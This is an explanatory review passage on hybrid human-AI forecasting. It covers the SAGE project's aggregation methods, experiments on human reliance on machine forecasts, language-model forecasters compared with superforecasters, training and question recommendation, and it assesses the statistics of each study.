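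Simple methods also tended to beat complex ones. PHE2 clearly outperformed a recurrent neural network, a type of model designed for sequences, and it needed fewer resources to run and was less likely to break. When the team combined forecasts, weighted averages usually beat machine-learning methods that used extra information, such as the wording of questions. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of training data, because few questions had closed in the early months and new data sources kept arriving. If they are right, complex methods should do better with more data.

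### The exception: anchor attention

One complex method did beat weighted averages. Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, describe a neural network that learns which forecasters to trust on which questions. It converts the text of a question into a list of numbers, called the anchor. It also converts each forecast into a list of numbers, called a key, which reflects the probabilities, the identity of the forecaster and features such as how much the crowd disagrees. The weight of a forecast depends on how well its key matches the anchor:

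wᵢ = exp(A·Kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(A·Kⱼ / √d)

Here A is the anchor, Kᵢ is the key for forecast i, and d is the number of entries in each key. The weights add up to 1. The same person can have a large weight on oil prices and a small one on elections. A standard attention network would instead compare earlier forecasts with the latest one, which would give too much influence to whoever forecast last.

Huang and colleagues tested the network on 375 questions, using 98,258 forecasts from 2,240 people and forecasts from three machine models. They trained it on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, then repeated this until they had tested it on every question. The network scored 0.251, compared with 0.304 for the best weighted average (p = 0.007).

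This 17% improvement is larger than SAGE's lead over the control, but it does not come from a live competition. The training questions could include some that closed after the test question, so the network could use track records that did not exist when people were making their forecasts. The weighted average had the same advantage, but the network probably benefits more from the extra data because it has more to learn. The result suggests that a complex method can outperform simpler ones when it has about 300 settled questions to learn from. The team's preference for simple methods still makes sense at the start of a season, when no questions have closed.

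Huang and colleagues also measured what the machine forecasts added, using only questions that had both human and machine forecasts. The network scored 0.297 with people alone, 0.318 with machines alone and 0.290 with both. The improvement of about 2% over people alone is close to the 2–3% that Benjamin and colleagues found with a different method. When the network's input did not identify who had made each forecast, the network scored 0.303 with or without the machine forecasts.

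### Forecasting with language models

SAGE's main machine models could only project a series of numbers. Language models can also read the news and reason about one-off events, and the best forecasting systems built on them now roughly match highly skilled people. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20 points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. On another test, ForecastBench, several systems have matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional track records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI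 models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

Combining AI with human or market forecasts helps in some cases. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets, using a Brier scale that runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2. The market scored 0.111, the AI 0.126, and a mixture with about a third of the weight on the AI 0.106. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where the AI was more accurate than the market, the mixture scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI's 0.075. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August 2026 had clearly beaten the market prices they were given. The survey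 *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident.

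## What helped individual forecasters: machine forecasts, training and question assignment

SAGE's 10% lead over the control group was a lead in combined forecasts, so it does not show what made individual people more accurate. To find out, the team ran several experiments on SAGE's own users during the 2019 trial. In the main one, Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned the 547 users to one of three displays:

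- **Data only** (190 people): a chart of past values, plus news articles from the research tool.
- **Data and model** (158 people): the same, plus the ARIMA forecast.
- **Adjustable models** (199 people): the same again, with controls for changing the type of model and the data it used. These users could also enter their own mean and variance for the quantity, which SAGE turned into probabilities.

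Charts and machine forecasts existed for only 177 of the 398 questions. On the other 221, all three groups saw essentially the same page. The table gives standardized Brier scores over all 398 questions, and more negative scores are better. A quarter of each group's scores were better than its 25th percentile.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
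| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 | 0.958 |
| Data only | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 | 0.987 |
| Data and model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 | 1.143 |
| Adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 | 0.989 |

The control group had the least help but the best mean and median scores. Within SAGE, the two groups that could see machine forecasts had better means than the data-only group, by 0.01 and 0.05. Benjamin and colleagues give no significance tests for these differences, which are small enough to be due to chance.

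SAGE's users did better than the control group only among the better forecasters. The 25th percentile score, where lower is better, was −0.537 for people who saw the ARIMA forecast and −0.486 for the control group. The gap was wider on questions with charts, at −0.618 against −0.545. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that machine forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones.

The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Standardizing gives single scores a standard deviation of 1, and the spreads in the table are all close to 1. Forecasters' averages over dozens of questions would vary much less, so the 25th percentile probably marks off the best quarter of scores, not the best quarter of forecasters. The data-and-model group also had the widest spread, which produces more very good scores and more very bad ones. Forecasters who occasionally followed an extreme machine forecast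 would create this pattern without being more skilled than the rest.

The control group was also a separate sample using a different platform, so its better mean does not show that charts did harm. But it suggests that SAGE's users improved the combined forecast without being more accurate as individuals, which can happen when two groups make different mistakes.

### Adjustable models and algorithm aversion

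The SAGE team made the display adjustable because of research on algorithm aversion. People tend to prefer advice from a person to the same advice from a machine, and they forgive a machine's errors less readily. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. The team expected the display's controls to have the same effect.

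Users hardly touched the controls. The adjustable group had the best mean score of the three SAGE groups, but it did poorly on questions with charts, the only ones where users could adjust anything. The controls cannot explain the group's lead, because it must have come from questions on which its page was the same as everyone else's.

Too few people used the controls for the experiment to show whether adjusting a model improves a forecast. Offering the option was not enough to get most people to use it. Workers on a flat weekly fee had little reason to spend time comparing ARIMA with exponential smoothing, and many probably could not have judged which suited the data.

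### How much weight people gave the machine

Abeliuk and colleagues studied trust more directly, using unpaid volunteers from the 2018 trial. They treated each forecast as a mixture of what the person already believed and what the machine predicted:

forecast = α × prior belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast

An α of 1 means the person ignored the machine forecast, and an α of 0 means they copied it. The average was 0.86. At that value, someone who would have said 40% and saw a machine forecast of 70% would answer 0.86 × 40 + 0.14 × 70, or about 44%.

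SAGE didn't ask people what they believed before showing them the machine forecast, so the researchers had to infer it. For volunteers who saw both the chart and the model, they estimated prior beliefs from the forecasts of volunteers who saw only the chart, on the same question at about the same time. Under the formula, showing the model should move the average forecast towards the machine's and multiply the variance of the forecasts by α². The researchers chose the α that best fitted both effects for each question and period. With α at 0.86, variance should fall by about 26%, and it fell by 29%, from 0.073 to 0.052. This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check, because the researchers had already used the spread of the forecasts to fit α.

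The method depends on the two groups starting with similar beliefs. This is doubtful, because the chart-only volunteers were more accurate even on questions where both groups saw the same screen. Abeliuk and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting people into a more skilled and a less skilled half and estimating separate priors for each. They measured skill on 126 other questions that had neither charts nor machine forecasts, so their measure is better evidence of skill than the percentiles from 2019.

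The two halves treated the machine differently:

| | More skilled | Less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the machine when it did not confirm their view | 15% | 7% |
| Increase when the machine was more helpful (by one standard deviation) | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Increase when the machine confirmed their view | 4.4 points | 7.6 points |

The machine counted as more helpful when it beat a larger share of the chart-only forecasters. Skilled people responded to its helpfulness about three times as strongly as the others, whose response was too small to distinguish from zero. Skilled people could not have known the machine's score in advance, so they must have been judging from the chart, the question or their own knowledge. People in general also gave the machine about two points more weight when its record on settled questions was one standard deviation better. They gave it slightly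 less weight on harder questions, although the article's discussion section states the opposite.

The last row of the table measures confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already thinks. Abeliuk and colleagues counted a machine forecast as "confirming" only if it gave the group's favoured answer at least as high a probability as the group did. If the group put "yes" at 70%, a machine forecast of 80% would be confirming and one of 60% would not, even though both favour "yes". Less skilled people showed the stronger bias. All these factors together explained only about 17% of the variation in α, so most of what determined people's reliance on the machine remains unknown.

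A high α is also ambiguous. People may have distrusted the machine, or they may have been confident in their own view and would have ignored a human adviser too. Some may not have looked at the green line, or may have thought it added little to the chart. The study cannot separate these explanations, so it is not good evidence of algorithm aversion. Abeliuk and colleagues note that people discount advice from other people in much the same way.

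### When ignoring the machine was right

SAGE's machine forecasts were often worse than the human ones, so giving them an average weight of 14% may have been reasonable. One question in 2018 was about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on 29 June. Early on, people with and without the machine forecast gave similar answers. Later, those without it moved towards the correct answer, while those who could see it stayed closer to the machine forecast.

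Abeliuk and colleagues simulated people relying on the machine more or less than they actually had. More reliance helped when the machine was better than at least half of the chart-only forecasters and hurt when it was worse, and the harm was larger than the benefit. They concluded that people were right to stay close to their own view unless they had strong reason to expect the machine to do better. Confirmation bias had little effect on accuracy, and most of its damage came from poor machine forecasts.

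The arithmetic of averaging supports their emphasis on judging when to use the machine. If every user gave the machine forecast a weight of 14%, a simple average of their forecasts would be the same as if nobody had seen it and SAGE had added it afterwards with the same weight. Showing it to people improves the average further only if they use it selectively or learn from it. The 6% improvement in combined forecasts from showing users machine forecasts could have come from selective use, from learning, or from the added weight alone.

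As one remedy, Abeliuk and colleagues propose telling people how well the machine is likely to do on each question, based on the data source and answer format. This looks difficult, because in 2019 the team's own software was poor at predicting which machine forecasts would beat the crowd. The problem extends beyond SAGE, and *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a recent review, lists trust calibration among the field's significant gaps.

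### Assistants that people can question

A SAGE user could look at the machine forecast but could not ask how the model had arrived at it. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, tested an assistant that could answer such questions. This is the preregistered study of overconfident advice mentioned at the end of the previous section. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the exchange rate of the rouble and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean. Each person had one of three chatbots:

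- GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to follow the habits of superforecasters;
- the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before);
- an older and weaker model, with instructions not to make forecasts.

People with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than those with the weak model, and people with the deliberately poor assistant had errors 28% smaller. The difference between the good and poor assistants was not significant. This is odd, because the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. When asked directly about the migrants, it gave a forecast that was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

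One question, about Bitcoin's "hash rate", accounts for much of the puzzle. Hash rate measures the network's computing power, but some people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price. The poor assistant led people to give much higher numbers, which happened to be nearer the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and five questions are a small basis for ranking two assistants.

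These effects are much larger than any in SAGE's display experiment, but the tasks differed. Participants in Schoenegger and colleagues' study could enter any number, and many probably had no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even a poor assistant could help them find the right order of magnitude. SAGE's users chose between ranges that already indicated plausible values, and often had a chart as well. The study also required everyone to use the chatbot at least once and excluded those who did not, whereas SAGE's users could ignore the machine forecasts. Because the comparison group also had a chatbot, the study does not measure the gain over people working alone.

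Unlike the SAGE team, they found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled forecasters, but their skill test used only three events and could easily have missed a difference. The effect on the crowd's median forecast was also unclear, and for the poor assistant it reversed when they removed the Bitcoin question.

### Half an hour of training

SAGE's training course took about 30 minutes. It used a cartoon story to teach probabilistic reasoning, explain how the machine models worked, and discuss how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. The team randomly assigned people either to the course or to popular articles about forecasting that contained no practical tips. Everyone did the assigned training or reading once, in their second active week, and could return to the material later.

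The team checked that the trained group had not been more accurate before the training. Afterwards, it was more accurate than the untrained group by a little over half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 65% of the time. The 0.56 is not comparable with the 0.126 for SAGE's lead over the control group, because that figure is for combined forecasts, not individual ones.

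People who saw an animated version were also more accurate than those who saw a static one (t(410) = 3.55, p < 0.001), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation if the groups were of equal size. They also made slightly more forecasts per question (d = 0.20, p = 0.049) and tried about 5% more questions (d = 0.23, p = 0.018). The last p-value does not match its test statistic. Both activity results are reported with t(342) = 1.98, which gives a p-value of about 0.049, while a p-value of 0.018 would need a t of about 2.4. The statistic may be a copying error, since the effect reported for questions tried is a little larger than the one for forecasts per question, but the evidence that animation led people to try more questions is uncertain either way.

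There is good outside evidence that brief training works. Chang, Chen and colleagues report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training lowered Brier scores by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of human-only tournaments. SAGE's result also suggests that training helps, but the size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the display experiment. SAGE's users had no advantage on average over the control group, which did not take the course. The groups used different platforms, which may have hidden a benefit. Benjamin and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 0.56.

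IARPA lists creating and evaluating "hybrid forecasting training materials" among the programme's accomplishments. The published results do not show whether the hybrid part of the course mattered. Lessons on probability alone might have produced the same gain, and the team does not report whether trained people used the machine forecasts differently.

### Recommending questions

Dozens of questions were open at any time, and SAGE's recommender ranked them for each person. It estimated how well the person would do on each question based on their record on similar ones, using the language model BERT to compare the wording. The ranking also depended on which questions the person had chosen before. The recommender moved neglected questions up the list and hid those that already had plenty of forecasts.

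The team tested personal question recommendations during the live season against a common ranking based on closing date and popularity. After about two months, people who received the personal recommendations began to do consistently better, and their advantage settled at around 7% of the Brier score. Benjamin and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant.

The cause of the decrease is less clear. A recommender changes which questions people answer, so it can lower their Brier scores by matching them to subjects they know or by steering them to easier questions. Only the first would make SAGE's forecasts better. A standardized score would help separate these effects, but the article reports only a relative decrease in Brier score. Hiding popular questions may have raised scores, if those were the easy ones.

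### Dropping weak forecasters

The team also ran a simulation using forecasts that people had already made. Each time a batch of questions closed, the simulation removed a percentage of the worst performers. A second version also capped the number of forecasts on popular questions once people largely agreed. Benjamin and colleagues scored a simple average of the remaining human forecasts, without machine forecasts or SAGE's usual weighting.

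| Forecasts kept | Share of all forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.397 |
| Random selection | 62% | 0.402 |
| Weak forecasters removed | 61% | 0.376 |
| Weak forecasters removed, popular questions capped | 38% | 0.375 |

Removing weak forecasters produced almost all of the 6% improvement. The cap then eliminated a further quarter of the forecasts without reducing accuracy. The simulation used only questions that had already closed to judge people, which made it fair in one important respect. The result fits Himmelstein and colleagues' finding that forecasting skill is fairly stable.

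But the simulation only deleted forecasts and did not move anyone to neglected questions, so it cannot show how accurate people would have been on those questions. SAGE itself might not have gained 6%, because its aggregation method already gave weak forecasters less weight and discarded older forecasts, which probably captured some of the same benefit. The saving in labour is clearer, since SAGE could have collected far fewer forecasts without losing accuracy.

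Other research also favours selecting skilled forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) advises managers to find and use "small, select crowds". Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, cite evidence that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than the method of eliciting or combining their forecasts. The usual way to find superforecasters, they write, is to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions over six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Keeping the top 2% of SAGE's 547 users would have left 11 people, identified only after the season ended.
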